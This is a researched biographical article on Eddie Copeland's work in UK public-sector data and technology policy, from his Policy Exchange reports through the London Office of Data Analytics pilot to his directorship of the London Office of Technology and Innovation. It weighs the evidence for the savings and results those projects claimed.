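# The career of Eddie Copeland in public-sector technology policy

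## Early career and the Policy Exchange reports, 2013 to 2016

Eddie Copeland is a British specialist in how governments use technology and data. He led technology policy at the think tank Policy Exchange from October 2013, then became director of government innovation at the foundation Nesta. Since 2019 he has directed the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), through which London's councils run joint digital and data projects. Most of his work addresses the problem that local public bodies keep a great deal of information about the same people and places in separate systems, and so cannot act on it together. He proposed early solutions in four Policy Exchange reports published between June 2014 and January 2016.

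Copeland came to the subject from politics and corporate IT. *Small Pieces Loosely Joined* (Copeland, 2015) lists a first degree in politics and philosophy from Bristol and a master's in international relations from Leicester. He had worked as a researcher for the MP Sir Alan Haselhurst and as an intern in the US Congress, and had managed global IT infrastructure projects at Accenture and Shell. He had also run development at the Perse School in Cambridge and founded a web start-up, Orier Digital. The reports reflect this background in project management and politics, as they deal more with who should hold data and who should give orders than with software.

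Policy Exchange is a think tank and educational charity that researches public policy and tries to persuade ministers and parties to adopt its proposals. Google and the data-storage firm EMC sponsored Copeland's 2014 report. Fujitsu, a large IT supplier, supported both of his 2015 reports and, with MasterCard and the network operator Arqiva, his last one in 2016. The authors took sole responsibility for the conclusions in the 2015 and 2016 reports.

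Copeland wanted to change councils, of which England and Wales had 375 in 2015. Each bought or built its own technology, and he put the number of separate "line-of-business" systems, which each run a particular council function, at about 28,000. In London, 32 boroughs and the City of London Corporation run most local services, while the Mayor and the Greater London Authority (GLA) handle city-wide matters such as transport. In *Big Data in the Big Apple*, Copeland compared this with New York, where the mayor hires and fires the heads of the main agencies and sets a budget of more than £45 billion. London's mayor had £14 billion, few executive powers and 33 largely autonomous councils to work with. City Hall systematically collected data from the boroughs only where the law required it, such as figures on school places.

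### A manifesto for the 2015 election

*Technology Manifesto*, by Copeland, Fink and Scott, made 33 recommendations in June 2014 to all the parties preparing for the May 2015 general election. Many concerned broadband, visas and start-ups. The part on government started from the Government Digital Service (GDS), a central unit founded in 2011 that had replaced more than 300 departmental and agency websites with gov.uk.

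Copeland and colleagues wanted GDS to move on to what they called "Government as a Platform". Departments would build their services from shared, standard parts instead of each commissioning its own versions. The parts would fit together because they followed open standards, published common formats that let different computer systems exchange data. GDS would look after the platform. Government would buy suitable products where they were already on the market rather than write its own code.

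They proposed a local GDS hub for councils inside Socitm, the association of council IT managers. The hub would help councils use the common parts, press for open standards and replace more than 400 websites with one. Participation would be voluntary, but they expected councils to join because the services would cost a fraction of what councils were already paying.

Two further proposals dealt with data. The first was for an Advanced Analytics Team in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, which would look for uses of large datasets and find savings of at least £1 billion beyond existing plans. Policy Exchange had first recommended such a team in 2012, before Copeland joined. The second was for an independent Committee of Data Ethics, with members from government, business, charities, the law and citizens' groups, which would write a Code for Responsible Analytics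 and advise on new uses of data. This was partly a response to the public row over care.data, a plan to pool patients' medical records. But civil servants had also told Policy Exchange that they held back from large-scale analysis because they had no agreed framework for when they could combine datasets, so the committee was meant to approve some uses of data as well as restrict others. Copeland later sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body with a similar purpose.

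### Fragmentation and the £10 billion target

*Small Pieces Loosely Joined* followed in January 2015 and dealt only with councils. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents them, projected a £12.4 billion gap between their income and spending by 2020. Copeland argued that fragmentation was the biggest barrier to using technology to close that gap.

Part of the cost is the technology itself. A council that buys alone has little bargaining power, and its supplier has to adapt each product to a unique set of existing systems. Moving records out of one supplier's format is expensive, so councils stay with their suppliers and competition weakens. But IT took only 3 to 6% of a typical council's budget, and Copeland was more worried about the effects on the rest of its work. Teams that cannot see each other's records struggle to share staff, coordinate visits or notice problems early.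 One council told him that it was missing families who needed help because the children went to school in the next borough, which held the attendance records.

His remedy was subsidiarity, the principle that central government should do only what cannot be done more locally. The title alludes to the internet, where independent networks can work together because they all use the same protocol. Copeland wanted central government to set open standards for the whole public sector and make them compulsory from 2025, but otherwise leave councils free to choose their own systems.

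The "app store" was the most original part of the plan. A council that wanted an online form for reporting noisy neighbours would post the request on a public marketplace, where companies, other organisations and volunteer programmers would bid to supply it. The winner would build the form to the open standards and connect it through one common interface. Other councils could then ask for the same form, which the supplier could provide at little extra cost, so the price would fall. A council that disliked the product could switch to a rival. A small Local Government Digital Service would run the marketplace, perhaps funded by a commission, and would build no apps itself. This was already quite different from the hub of 2014. By the summer after the election, Copeland had gone further. Computer Weekly's *GDS will not scale locally with continued bespoke approach* reports that he told an event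 held by the industry body techUK that a local government digital service "is not the answer", because government must forever maintain and secure any code it writes for itself. The argument is serious, but it also suited the technology companies in the room and the think tank's sponsors.

He proposed an Office of Data Responsibility to address the legal obstacles. It would be attached to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Councils were each taking their own legal advice, so when several tried to share data, the most cautious lawyer could stop them all. The new office would issue a single interpretation of the law for the whole public sector, review novel uses of data and accredit councils' privacy and ethics policies. These duties included much of what the 2014 manifesto had assigned to the ethics committee. He also proposed that each city have an office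 of data analytics, a small team that would combine data from several public bodies to show where staff should act first.

Copeland conceded that it was "extremely challenging" to estimate the savings, and then proposed that councils set a target of at least £10 billion by 2020. These are the estimates behind it:

| Measure | Estimated saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shared capabilities | £1 billion, over five years in the report's summary but ten in its conclusion | An NHS recruitment website, launched in 2003 |
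| City data offices | Some services five times as efficient; no sum of money | Building inspections in New York |
| Fraud detection | No sum; fraud costs councils £1.3 billion a year | A trial in Gravesham that found £108,000 of tenancy fraud |
| More shared services | A rise to more than £500 million a year | £357 million already saved in 2014 |
| Community Budgets | £9.4 billion to £20.6 billion over five years | Ernst & Young's projection from four pilots |
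| Replacing bespoke IT | "Hundreds of millions" | No worked figure |

Without Community Budgets, the target cannot be met. Shared capabilities would contribute £1 billion on the more generous timetable. Raising the yearly gain from shared services from £357 million to £500 million would add about £0.7 billion over five years, and bespoke IT would add less than £1 billion. Together these come to less than £3 billion. Eliminating all fraud, which nobody expected councils to do, would add another £6.5 billion, but the total would still fall short.

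Community Budgets were a scheme in which the council, police, health service and other bodies in one area pooled money and redesigned services to prevent problems early. The accounting firm Ernst & Young's estimate for the LGA covered the whole public sector, so much of the savings would go to hospitals, prisons or the benefits system and would not reduce the councils' own £12.4 billion gap. In figures that Copeland reproduced, Greater Manchester projected that its new approach to 240 families would return 44 pence for each £1 spent over the first two years, against an estimated 32 pence under the old one, though it expected much better returns later. Better data was at most one condition of such savings, since the scheme also needed separate organisations to give up control of their budgets.

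None of this appeared in the publicity. In the report's press release, *Smarter use of technology and data could save local authorities £10 billion*, Copeland named fraud detection, data sharing between neighbouring councils and the end of bespoke IT as the ways to make the savings. He did not mention Community Budgets. The publicity also changed the report's "at least" £10 billion to "up to" £10 billion. The local government minister, Kris Hopkins, welcomed the findings and told councils to make the necessary savings.

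Socitm (2015), which had contributed to the research, called many of the recommendations sound but objected to the emphasis on councils' supposed failure to save money and work together. It said nearly every council already shared some service with another. Copeland's own figure of at least 337 councils with shared services supports this. His better point was that sharing could not grow much further without common data, which Socitm did not address in its short statement.

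In the trade press, UKAuthority's *Policy Exchange offers building blocks for local digital* doubted whether any of the plan would happen. It said people inside and outside government had been making the same complaints for at least 20 years, and that officials had spent five years discussing one of the recommendations, a merger of the separate secure networks used by councils and the NHS. It warned that the new offices might become new bureaucracies and that a council cutting front-line services would struggle to justify hiring data analysts. It said that having half the plan in place within five years would be an achievement.

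### New York's data office as a model for London

Copeland's next report was about the city data office, the one proposal that already had a working example, the New York City Mayor's Office of Data Analytics (MODA). MODA grew out of the work of Mike Flowers, a lawyer who joined City Hall in 2009. In Iraq he had seen army analysts use records of past bombings to find the safest route through Baghdad. He hired his first analyst through Craigslist, and the team began with old data and Excel spreadsheets. Mayor Michael Bloomberg made the office official in April 2013. By then its nine staff used data from about 40 city agencies.

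Copeland described its method in ten steps and followed them through one case, the "illegal conversions" in which landlords carve up homes into overcrowded and dangerous flats:

1. Analysts spend time with front-line staff. At the Department of Buildings they learned that each borough office printed out its complaints and mostly inspected them in order of arrival.
2. They look for a decision that data could improve. Here it was which complaint to inspect first.
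3. Both sides agree a plan, in this case for three months' work.
4. Analysts find out how staff create the records. Some complaints seemed to have closed very fast, for example, only because an inspection was already in the diary.
5. The agency and MODA sign a memorandum on the purpose of the project and the protection of the data.
6. MODA loads the records into its database and ties each one to a location, so that everything the city knows about a building lines up.
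7. Analysts test which facts predict trouble. The likeliest sites were single-family homes of below-average value and under 3,000 square feet, above all those with unpaid tax, mortgage liens or earlier violations.
8. Staff check the results and try them out. MODA had assumed that risk rose steadily with a building's age. Discussion with the department showed that the real dividing line was the building code of 1938. In a 60-day trial in Queens, MODA also counted inspection attempts, in case the results improved merely because people were trying harder.
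9. MODA automates the model. The department's mainframe could not run it, so a web service marked the urgent complaints before they arrived.
10. The mark goes on the daily list, and the city tracks how long each dangerous flat stays occupied.

The department received more than 18,000 such complaints a year. About 8% of them, or 1,400, led inspectors to a flat so dangerous that they had to order people out. With MODA's ranking, inspectors found 70% of these cases in the first 30% of their visits. That is about 980 cases, or 2.3 times the 420 they would have found by visiting in random order. Copeland called this a "233% improvement", though the increase is 133%. The comparison with random order also slightly overstates the gain, because the department had already been giving priority to complaints with phrases such as "no exit".

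These numbers are hard to reconcile with the ones he had published five months earlier. *Small Pieces Loosely Joined* cited 25,000 complaints and reported that the share of investigations ending in an order to leave rose from 13% to 70%, hence the "fivefold" gain in efficiency. On the June figures, the first 5,400 visits would uncover 980 dangerous flats, a success rate of 18%, and the gain across roughly the first third of the workload is a little over twofold. A rate of 70% might hold for a much smaller group of top-ranked complaints.

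Fire inspections gave a stronger result. The fire department visited more than 25,000 buildings a year that it thought were at risk. Before it used MODA's model, inspectors found 21% of the most severe violations in the first quarter of their visits, slightly worse than chance. With the model, they found 71%. Both sets of figures come from the office's own annual report for 2013. As Copeland noted, the total number of fire inspections stayed the same because the department had to follow up every complaint. The model got inspectors to the worst buildings sooner, which may well save lives but does not by itself save a council money.

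His single recommendation for London was that City Hall set up a MODA under a chief analytics officer who would report to the mayor. The GLA's existing Intelligence team could form its core. It could start with data already available and a problem close to New York's, such as "beds in sheds", the illegal lettings in garages and outbuildings that several boroughs were struggling to find. One argument for a central team was that 33 councils would need 528 separate agreements if each agreed terms with all the others, but only 33 if they used a hub. In January Copeland had treated open standards as the foundation of everything, but New York had matched its agencies' records without them, and he now thought them useful but unnecessary.

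The harder difference was that a London mayor had far less authority than Bloomberg had in New York. Even there, agencies had given legal and technical reasons not to share data, and Bloomberg had overcome them by applying pressure from the top. Copeland named the boroughs' cooperation as the greatest challenge. He proposed persuasion, matched funding from central government and a rule that only those who shared data could use the pool. He later said that the work was harder in practice than in his reports.

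In May 2015, Andrew Collinge of the GLA replied to an article by Copeland on the public sector's failure to share data. His post, *Everyone loves a sharer* (Collinge, 2015), declined to take sides but admitted that data moved between London's public bodies at "a trickle". On 17 June he responded to the New York report in *Looking east as well as west… and plenty more besides* (Collinge, 2015), calling it "a great piece of work" and backing a London Office for Data Analytics. But he thought the report was too modest, given that five years had passed since Flowers started. He argued that a London office should take on infrastructure and consumer markets such as energy, as well as inspections. He also wanted it to build common standards and a shared data architecture, which Copeland had just decided could wait.

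The two men agreed on the main obstacle. Collinge considered cultural problems a bigger obstacle than technical or legal ones, and wrote that the plan would fail unless London could "cajole, encourage, indeed enforce" a better supply of data. City Hall had no obvious way to enforce this.

### Data offices as a condition of devolution

The Conservative government elected in May 2015 was negotiating to hand powers and budgets to English city regions, on condition that each elected a mayor. In January 2016, *Smart Devolution* (Scott and Copeland, 2016) proposed that each city should also have to agree to set up an office of data analytics before receiving the powers. Copeland had suggested the idea at the end of the New York report. *Smart Devolution* made it the centre of eleven recommendations, and also called for matched funding from Whitehall and a duty on each office to supply data on what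 the new powers were achieving.

The argument was that devolution and "smart city" technology could each supply what the other lacked. A new mayor would take charge of several councils that had never worked as one unit and had no shared information about where the problems were. Companies selling sensors and smart street lighting had to deal with separate councils, each with its own budget; 26 of the 64 largest towns and cities in the UK came under more than one local authority. A mayor with a data office would be a single customer who knew what information the city was missing.

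Scott and Copeland also wanted cities to replace their open data portals, which give public data away, with a City Data Marketplace where public bodies, companies and citizens could buy, sell, request or donate data. Prices would reflect the value of the results, not the volume of data. In one example, they suggested requiring lorries in city centres to share their GPS records, which the data office would combine with cyclists' phone signals to find the most dangerous shared routes. Sellers would have to show that they followed the regulator's code on making data anonymous.

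The report came closest to its sponsors' interests when it recommended that cities use data from mobile networks and electronic payment companies, and make the most of the networks those companies already ran. Such firms do hold information that councils lack, so the advice was not necessarily wrong, but Arqiva and MasterCard, which supported the work, stood to gain from a market in that information. In Osborne Clarke's *Devolution presents smart city opportunity* (2016), an Arqiva director welcomed the prospect of "a nudge to cities through the devolution agenda" and complained that many smart city projects never got past a small trial.

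Policy Exchange dates Copeland's time there from 2013 to 2015, so he was leaving or had left by the time the report came out. He kept promoting the idea at Nesta, and in a speech in Manchester in November 2016 he urged the new mayors to begin with basic data mechanisms. At the same time, the GLA, Nesta and a group of London boroughs were starting to pilot the office he had proposed.

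## Nesta and the pilot of a London data office, 2016 to 2019

Nesta is an endowed British charity that researches new ideas, many of them for public services, and helps governments try them out. Copeland joined in January 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *In pursuit of radical change* (2017). He was still its director of government innovation on 23 May 2019, when *Eddie Copeland to head London Office of Technology and Innovation* (Say, 2019) reported his next appointment. A Computer Weekly profile gives his time at Nesta as a decade, but these dates put it at about three and a half years.

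By March 2018 he oversaw eight teams, DataIQ reported. Their work ranged from the use of evidence in policy to volunteering in public services. One scheme, Innovate to Save, gave Welsh public bodies and charities grants to test an idea. If the idea worked, they could get loans, which they repaid from the savings. While at Nesta, Copeland also wrote his principles for the public-sector use of algorithms and sat on the Smart London Board, which advised the mayor on technology. The project closest to his earlier work was the London Office of Data Analytics (LODA), a trial of the data office he had proposed at Policy Exchange.

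In *London to pilot LODA with Nesta*, Copeland (2016) admitted that he had sounded like "a broken record" about New York's data office and said it was time to test the model in Britain. He wanted evidence that combining data across a city could save councils real money, because he would need that evidence to win budgets and political support for permanent offices. Nesta would run one pilot with the Greater London Authority, where Andrew Collinge was his main partner, and another in North East England.

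### Choosing a problem

The boroughs suggested about 20 problems, and Nesta and the GLA cut the list to six. On 21 June 2016, staff from 15 boroughs met to score them, after a talk by Mike Flowers, who had founded the New York office. They asked whether good data existed on each problem, and whether work on it would save significant money, could produce results in about two months and could rely mostly on non-personal data.

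Bulk buying and recycling came top with 13.5 points each, ahead of finding unlicensed houses in multiple occupation (HMOs) with 13. The organisers still chose HMOs because they doubted bulk buying would show a definite effect in time, according to GLA and Nesta's *London Office of Data Analytics Challenge Workshop Report* (2016).

The lowest score, 8, went to finding troubled families whose children attended school in another borough. Copeland had used this problem in 2015 to show why councils needed to share data. But the boroughs expected any savings to come late, some thought they already knew of most such families, and helping a family required using personal data about it. The criteria suited a short pilot but disadvantaged the problems for which sharing data across boroughs mattered most.

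At the time, a shared home needed a mandatory HMO licence if it had at least three storeys and five or more unrelated occupants who formed two or more households and shared facilities. Some boroughs had an estimated 15,000 HMOs, of which perhaps 10 to 20% had the right licence. Councils were losing licence fees, and the unlicensed homes included some of the most dangerous and exploitative in the capital.

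The task was considerably harder than New York's search for illegally divided flats, to which the workshop report compared it. New York's analysts ranked residents' complaints and knew what inspectors had found after earlier ones. The London team wanted to identify suspicious addresses from a borough's entire housing stock, usually without any complaint about them.

### How the model worked

The original plan was a 100-day pilot in five or more neighbouring boroughs, ending in December 2016. Instead, 12 boroughs from all over London took part and the work lasted a year. The boroughs could not spare their own analysts, so the organisers hired a small company, ASI Data Science.

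ASI began with Westminster and Lambeth. It asked housing inspectors what a likely HMO looked like, and they named features such as the height and age of the building or a shop on the ground floor. ASI then looked for council records that might reveal those features. Only Westminster could supply them at that stage, and it provided 44 datasets, including records of noise complaints, antisocial behaviour, council tax bands, housing benefit and dumped rubbish. ASI matched the records to addresses using Unique Property Reference Numbers (UPRNs).

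ASI then trained a model to recognise which combinations of records pointed to an HMO. Councils knew of some homes that were definitely HMOs, but few had a list of homes that definitely were not. ASI therefore treated the problem like detecting rare financial frauds and adapted a balanced random forest. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts properties through a series of questions about their records. In a balanced one, each tree is trained on similar numbers of rare and ordinary cases, because otherwise a model could label every home "not an HMO" and be right almost every time.

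The trees' combined votes gave each property a score for how likely it was to be an HMO. *LODA Pilot Update* (Dragicevic and Tonkiss, 2016) explained that the council's housing team would receive a ranked list of the properties, and that inspectors would visit the most likely ones first.

ASI set two tests for the model before inspections began. It should identify at least half of the HMOs the council already knew about and flag only 1 to 4% of the borough's homes. The Westminster prototype of November 2016 identified half of the known HMOs and produced a list of 671 properties to inspect. Four of the model's 40 features accounted for 90% of its predictive power.

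In an early 2017 Nesta post, *London Office of Data Analytics pilot*, Copeland described this version as "500 per cent more accurate than picking a property at random". No inspector had yet used the list, so the figure came from a comparison with known HMOs in Westminster's records. Such a test can mislead because a landlord who hides an HMO may leave different traces in council records from one who applies for a licence.

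*London Office of Data Analytics Pilot* (Armstrong, 2016) reported that ASI first planned to rely on data that all or most of the boroughs held. ASI dropped this plan because known HMOs were so rare and housing varied so much from place to place. Instead, it built a separate model for each borough from whatever records that borough could provide. This was a sensible technical choice, but it weakened the pilot as a test of Copeland's main idea. The pilot's first aim was to find out whether boroughs that combined their data could improve services in ways that none could alone. With separate models, the boroughs shared a contractor, a method and a legal agreement, but much less data.

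### What the inspections found

The GLA and the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that runs policy experiments, helped design a randomised trial. Inspectors would visit some properties from the model's list and others that the council had found in its usual way, without knowing which were which. The difference in success rates would show whether the model improved on the council's usual method, and by how much.

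Most boroughs never got that far. Nesta's *Piloting the London Office of Data Analytics*, which Copeland wrote with colleagues at Nesta and the GLA in December 2017, gives these results:

| Result | Boroughs |
|---|---|
| Model good enough to try out | 4 |
| Model recognised at least half of known HMOs but flagged too many homes | 4 |
| Too few known HMOs to train a model | 2 |
| Too little data for a workable model | 1 |
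| No data submitted | 1 |

Even the four successes depended on the organisers relaxing a standard to let more boroughs into the trial. They had wanted a list of about 1% of a borough's properties, but only Westminster met that standard.

The boroughs were then unable to run the trial as planned. Some inspected fewer than 30 properties a month and others more than 100. Some only followed up tip-offs, so they had no planned inspections to use as a comparison. Visiting the properties on both lists could double the work. Boroughs dropped the comparison and only checked whether properties on the model's list were HMOs that needed a licence, and found none.

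Nesta and the GLA published no accuracy figure. They could not calculate one because they had no confirmed examples of homes that were not HMOs, and the trial meant to provide them had been abandoned. They also did not publish the number of properties that inspectors visited, which makes the result hard to interpret. If one address in ten on a list were an unlicensed HMO, inspectors would still find none in ten visits about a third of the time, but they would almost always find at least one in 100. The pilot showed that the model failed in four boroughs and never reached the inspectors in eight, but it did not prove that the method could not work.

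### Data, lawyers and staff

In the same early 2017 post, Copeland wrote that councils' different technology and data standards were "no barrier" to joint projects, and that the data science had proved "the easy bit". Boroughs could send their records in almost any format. The final report, which Copeland co-wrote, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Some systems identified a property by its UPRN, others by map coordinates or by an address that was incomplete or written differently elsewhere. Matching the records took a great deal of time. Many did not distinguish flats from houses, or rented homes from owner-occupied ones.

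The report concluded that a council that could not link its own records would find it "extremely challenging" to work with anyone else's. It urged public bodies to buy data-matching tools and use UPRNs consistently. Copeland had decided in 2015 that a data office could work without common standards, and the pilot led him to at least partly reverse that view.

The legal work went better. In a couple of months, five boroughs drafted an agreement that allowed all 12 to share data with ASI and that other projects could reuse. But councils differed in how much risk they would accept with the same data, even when it was not personal or sensitive. Some caution was reasonable, because ASI's list of ideal records included late council tax payments, housing benefit claims and the number of surnames registered at each address, even though the organisers had looked for a problem that needed little personal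 data. The final report recommended that a permanent LODA employ lawyers to give all the boroughs consistent advice. This was a London version of the Office of Data Responsibility that Copeland had proposed in 2015.

The pilot also needed more staff than expected, and in a couple of boroughs the people leading the work moved to other jobs. One borough would have had to pay a supplier to extract its housing benefit data. ASI struggled to give 12 councils detailed help at once. The organisers admitted that they should have involved inspectors throughout, not only at the start to describe a typical HMO. Copeland's 2015 report on New York had included that step.

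### What followed the pilot

The North East pilot also failed. Seven local authorities joined, with support from the Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre. They chose to work on the harm done by alcohol, a problem they shared with the police, the ambulance service and social workers. Copeland (2016) had said in *Offices of Data Analytics* that each pilot needed a strong chance of measurable results within a few months. He later called the North East pilot "ultimately unsuccessful" because the partners had never settled what they would do differently once they had better information. Nesta went on to work with Essex Police and Essex County Council on finding businesses that exploited slave labour.

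In London, Barking and Dagenham tried again on its own between July and September 2017. Its analysts, who knew the area, noticed that about 50 of the borough's roughly 300 known HMOs were new flats on a single site with hardly any records, which had distorted the first model. They removed the flats and kept ASI's method. The best predictors were the number of habitable rooms, the number of occupants, turnover on the electoral register and council tax reductions. The borough confirmed that the property at the top of the new list was an unlicensed HMO. One correct address is weak evidence, but the 12 boroughs working together had found none.

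Hackney, another of the 12, later built its own model. According to GeoPlace, which manages national address data, the council linked more than 240 data fields to its list of residential properties and first estimated which homes were privately rented, information that ASI had lacked. Enforcement officers see the predictions and the main facts behind each one on a dashboard, then decide whether to investigate.

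The GLA reworked ASI's code from October 2017 and then sought money for a new tool. In January 2019 Mulley (2019), an official at the housing ministry, awarded it the full £205,375 it had asked for. £150,000 was for an "HMO identifier", £50,000 was for improving the mayor's existing database of rogue landlords, and the rest was for staff time. Boroughs would use a private side of the identifier to search for unlicensed HMOs, and tenants would use a public side to look up the licensing rules for their homes. The tool would start from public sources such as rental advertisements and energy certificates, and councils could add their own records. That design took account of the trouble boroughs had had in supplying data, but the Mayor of London's *MD2416 Pan-London HMO identifier tool*, which approved the spending, did not mention the pilot. It rated the risk of the tool not being fit for purpose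 as low.

The GLA expected to finish by October 2019. In November 2020 the mayor launched a Property Licence Checker, which matches the public side of the plan. It told renters whether their home needed a licence and sent them to the borough to find out whether it had one, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor launches Property Licence Checker* (2020). Bdaily's *Mayor of London's services protect half a million renters from rogue landlords* (2022) reported that people had used it more than 125,000 times by November 2022. The launch announcement did not mention a search tool for the boroughs, and City Hall does not appear to have released one. The checker may well help tenants, but it does not do what LODA set out to do.

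LODA became the City Data Analytics Programme, which the mayor set up in 2017 within the GLA's intelligence team, where Copeland had suggested basing it two years earlier. Nesta put the programme's funding at £365,000, including gifts in kind, and its staff time at the equivalent of three full-time people. The programme hired its own data scientist because outside firms had proved expensive and took what they learned away with them. It was to connect data one project at a time rather than build a single warehouse for all of London. GLA staff ran its projects alongside their other work.

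### Ways of working before technology

One lesson Copeland listed from Nesta was that a project that misses its goal is a failure only if nobody learns from it. The lesson he repeated most in these years was that public bodies should decide how they want to work before they choose any technology. He told the Centre for Public Impact in 2017 that organisations kept getting excited about the latest invention and then adding it to their old ways of working. His preferred example was Greater Manchester, where ten councils were combining their data, including truancy records, to avoid overlooking vulnerable families.

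He developed the argument in a draft guide for senior managers, which he summarised in Nesta's *Nine big messages on digital government that public sector leaders should understand*. The first message is that technology should enable innovation rather than drive it. The second is that leaders can broadly assume technology will do whatever they want. The third is that the public sector has seen rapid invention in its tools but almost none in the structures and processes around them. From this Copeland concluded that basic technology with excellent operations achieves more than advanced technology with a bad process. He also concluded that managers should redesign a whole service, not just its website, and that the gains depend mainly on how much of the process they are willing to change.

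The remaining three messages are about management. Agile projects, which proceed in short rounds of testing and revision, cannot succeed under old rules for budgets and procurement. Technology teams should be demanding customers who set clear standards for what they buy or build. Leadership teams are responsible for creating the conditions digital projects need to thrive.

The pilots support much of this. The North East partners had not decided what to do with their information, and the London boroughs could not fit the trial into their inspection routines. The second message is harder to defend. Eight of the 12 boroughs dropped out before any inspector had to change how they worked, because the data was missing or the model could not narrow the search enough. The last message also raises a difficulty for joint projects, because the London pilot depended on 12 leadership teams and neither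 Nesta nor the GLA could give orders to any of them.

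## Directing LOTI since 2019

The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) gave the boroughs a permanent team for the kind of joint project that the LODA pilot had attempted. Boroughs choose to join LOTI and pay a yearly fee, so they help decide what it does and can leave if it is not worth the money.

The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, proposed LOTI in a 2018 programme for digital services, according to *MD2373 London Office of Technology and Innovation*, the decision that approved the Greater London Authority's share of the funding. He wanted boroughs to share the cost and risk of new technology, agree common standards and spread what worked. Emily Middleton, now a director general at GDS, led the design of the office, according to her government profile, *Emily Middleton* (2024).

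The plan was for London Councils to host a team of three with a budget of £440,000 a year. The GLA and London Councils would each contribute £100,000, and each member borough would contribute £30,000. Fifteen boroughs joined, though the budget had assumed eight and the GLA would not have gone ahead with fewer than six.

LOTI's launch slipped from April to June 2019, and Omid Shiraji was interim director during the preparations. On 23 May, Say reported Copeland's appointment but gave no starting date. Four days later, WiredGov's *London Office for Technology & Innovation (LOTI) launches 10 June* (2019) still named Shiraji as interim director. LOTI launched on 10 June, and London Councils' *'New era of digital transformation' boosted* introduced Copeland as its head.

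LOTI now has 28 of the 32 London boroughs as members, 13 staff and a core budget of £1 million a year, according to the Greater London Authority (GLA)'s *DD2789 London Office of Technology and Innovation*, which renewed the grant for 2025-26. The borough fee has risen to £33,000. The GLA still pays up to £100,000, so its share of the core budget has fallen from 23% to about 10%.

### From a wanted change to a result

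A LOTI project should start with a change that LOTI's members want to see in Londoners' lives. The members then work out what stands in the way and whether technology would help. LOTI's *Our Approach* describes this as an extension of the Design Council's "double diamond", in which a team explores a problem widely before defining it, then considers many solutions before choosing one.

In a 2022 Computer Weekly interview (*Eddie Copeland, director, London Office of Technology and Innovation*), he said this had probably helped boroughs work together more than anything else LOTI had done. People who disagreed about a problem or its solution could still agree on the change they wanted.

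LOTI paid for a project in Hackney and Newham from a Covid-19 innovation fund that it launched in late 2020. The boroughs wanted to reduce the number of already struggling people who became homeless, lost their children to care or needed long-term social care. They surveyed 250 frontline staff, who described unclear expectations, a lack of time and difficulty working with other services.

The boroughs therefore trained staff to notice signs of trouble during ordinary conversations and held sessions where colleagues could support one another. They built an online tool for referring residents to local services and a simple system for tracking cases. Hackney also tried "link workers", who approached residents, found help for them and dealt with other agencies on their behalf.

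The Greater London Authority's *Evaluation of the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI)* (2024) reports that the link workers contacted more than 300 residents and made 116 referrals. More than 150 staff in Newham and 45 in Hackney took the conversation training. Researchers from University College London interviewed 18 frontline staff about the new service. Staff feedback was good, but nobody measured whether fewer residents reached a crisis.

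The pilot cost £82,500. The GLA concluded that it would pay for itself if it prevented two crises, but this depends on the type of crisis. By the GLA's figures, preventing two homelessness applications would save councils about £53,000 over ten years, less than the pilot cost. Keeping one child out of care would save £564,500.

### Three or four boroughs at a time

Copeland first assumed that every borough should join every project. LOTI also let members suggest and vote on ideas, which produced what he called, in *What's the LOTI Model?*, a "hodge-podge" of unrelated work. His staff now look for problems that several boroughs share, propose projects and choose which to pursue at a monthly meeting of the boroughs' digital chiefs. Each project needs at least three boroughs to test something that others could copy.

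He had learned that boroughs differ in their politics, priorities, contracts and technical skill. One digital chief told the Greater London Authority that LOTI had asked every member for a list of its computer systems and their contract end dates, but only one or two had supplied it. In the GLA's survey of members, 75% named lack of time and capacity as a barrier to working together. Copeland told Computer Weekly that the reality was "way harder than any of my reports", and that smaller groups had let LOTI move faster and kept people motivated. He makes an exception for the rules on data sharing, which work only if everyone follows them.

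Small groups make it easier to start, but the plan also relies on other boroughs copying the result, which has gone less well. The Hackney and Newham project produced a toolkit for other councils, but only 22% of the survey's respondents had used anything from the project, compared with 71% who had used the London-wide data-sharing agreements.

Shared software has been even harder. LOTI helped to develop Dapian, a tool that guides staff through the privacy checks they must make before using personal data, and paid for eight boroughs' first year of licences. The GLA could not find out how many checks the boroughs had completed with it or how many of them later paid for their own licences.

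### Data sharing, Covid-19 and cyber defence

In its first year, LOTI focused on what Copeland called "fixing the plumbing". One of its launch projects was to spread Hackney's scheme for recruiting local people as digital apprentices. In 2020, 104 apprentices from the boroughs attended training sessions with Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, at a cost to LOTI of £26 each. The GLA had no data on what the apprentices did next.

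LOTI's best-documented result came from its work on data sharing. Each council used to negotiate its own agreement whenever it needed to exchange personal data with a body such as the Metropolitan Police, and this could take years. In early 2021, staff from five boroughs and the police drafted a single London-wide agreement on sharing data to protect children, and the parties signed it within three months. By 2023, the same method had produced 20 agreements, on subjects from gang violence to adult safeguarding. LOTI and the police jointly fund a specialist to lead this work. The specialist does part of what Copeland had wanted an Office of Data Responsibility to do.

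The GLA estimated that a shared agreement took 61 days of staff time, compared with 578 if each council made its own, and could save £1.4 million over two years. The times it lists for the shared method add up to about 75 days, which would reduce the saving to £1.35 million.

What the boroughs would have done without LOTI is more uncertain. The Greater London Authority (GLA) assumed that they would have drafted 13 of the 20 agreements separately, 33 times each, and its estimates of staff time came from the specialist whose post LOTI helps fund. Boroughs short of legal and data staff might have gone without some of those 13, in which case LOTI increased data sharing but saved less money. When the GLA renewed the grant, it dropped the word "potentially" and said the work had delivered the £1.4 million.

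Covid-19 dominated the second year. Copeland told Computer Weekly that boroughs worked out together which signs of vulnerability to look for in their data, so that they and local charities could get food and medicine to the right households. LOTI and the GLA also helped boroughs obtain MasterCard and Strava data to see how high streets were recovering, because the official statistics were a year old. Copeland said the work persuaded chief executives that data could guide their decisions. This account comes from LOTI itself, although one borough told the GLA that the data-sharing agreements had been very useful during the pandemic.

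The GLA then gave LOTI £1.3 million to work on digital exclusion, which affects people who lack the equipment, connection or skills to use online services. LOTI mapped the problem across London and developed a support service, Get Online London, with the charity Good Things Foundation. In July 2023 LOTI secured another £1.2 million for the service. In the GLA's survey, 82% of respondents had used its outputs, a higher share than for any other project. The evaluation did not estimate how many residents it had helped.

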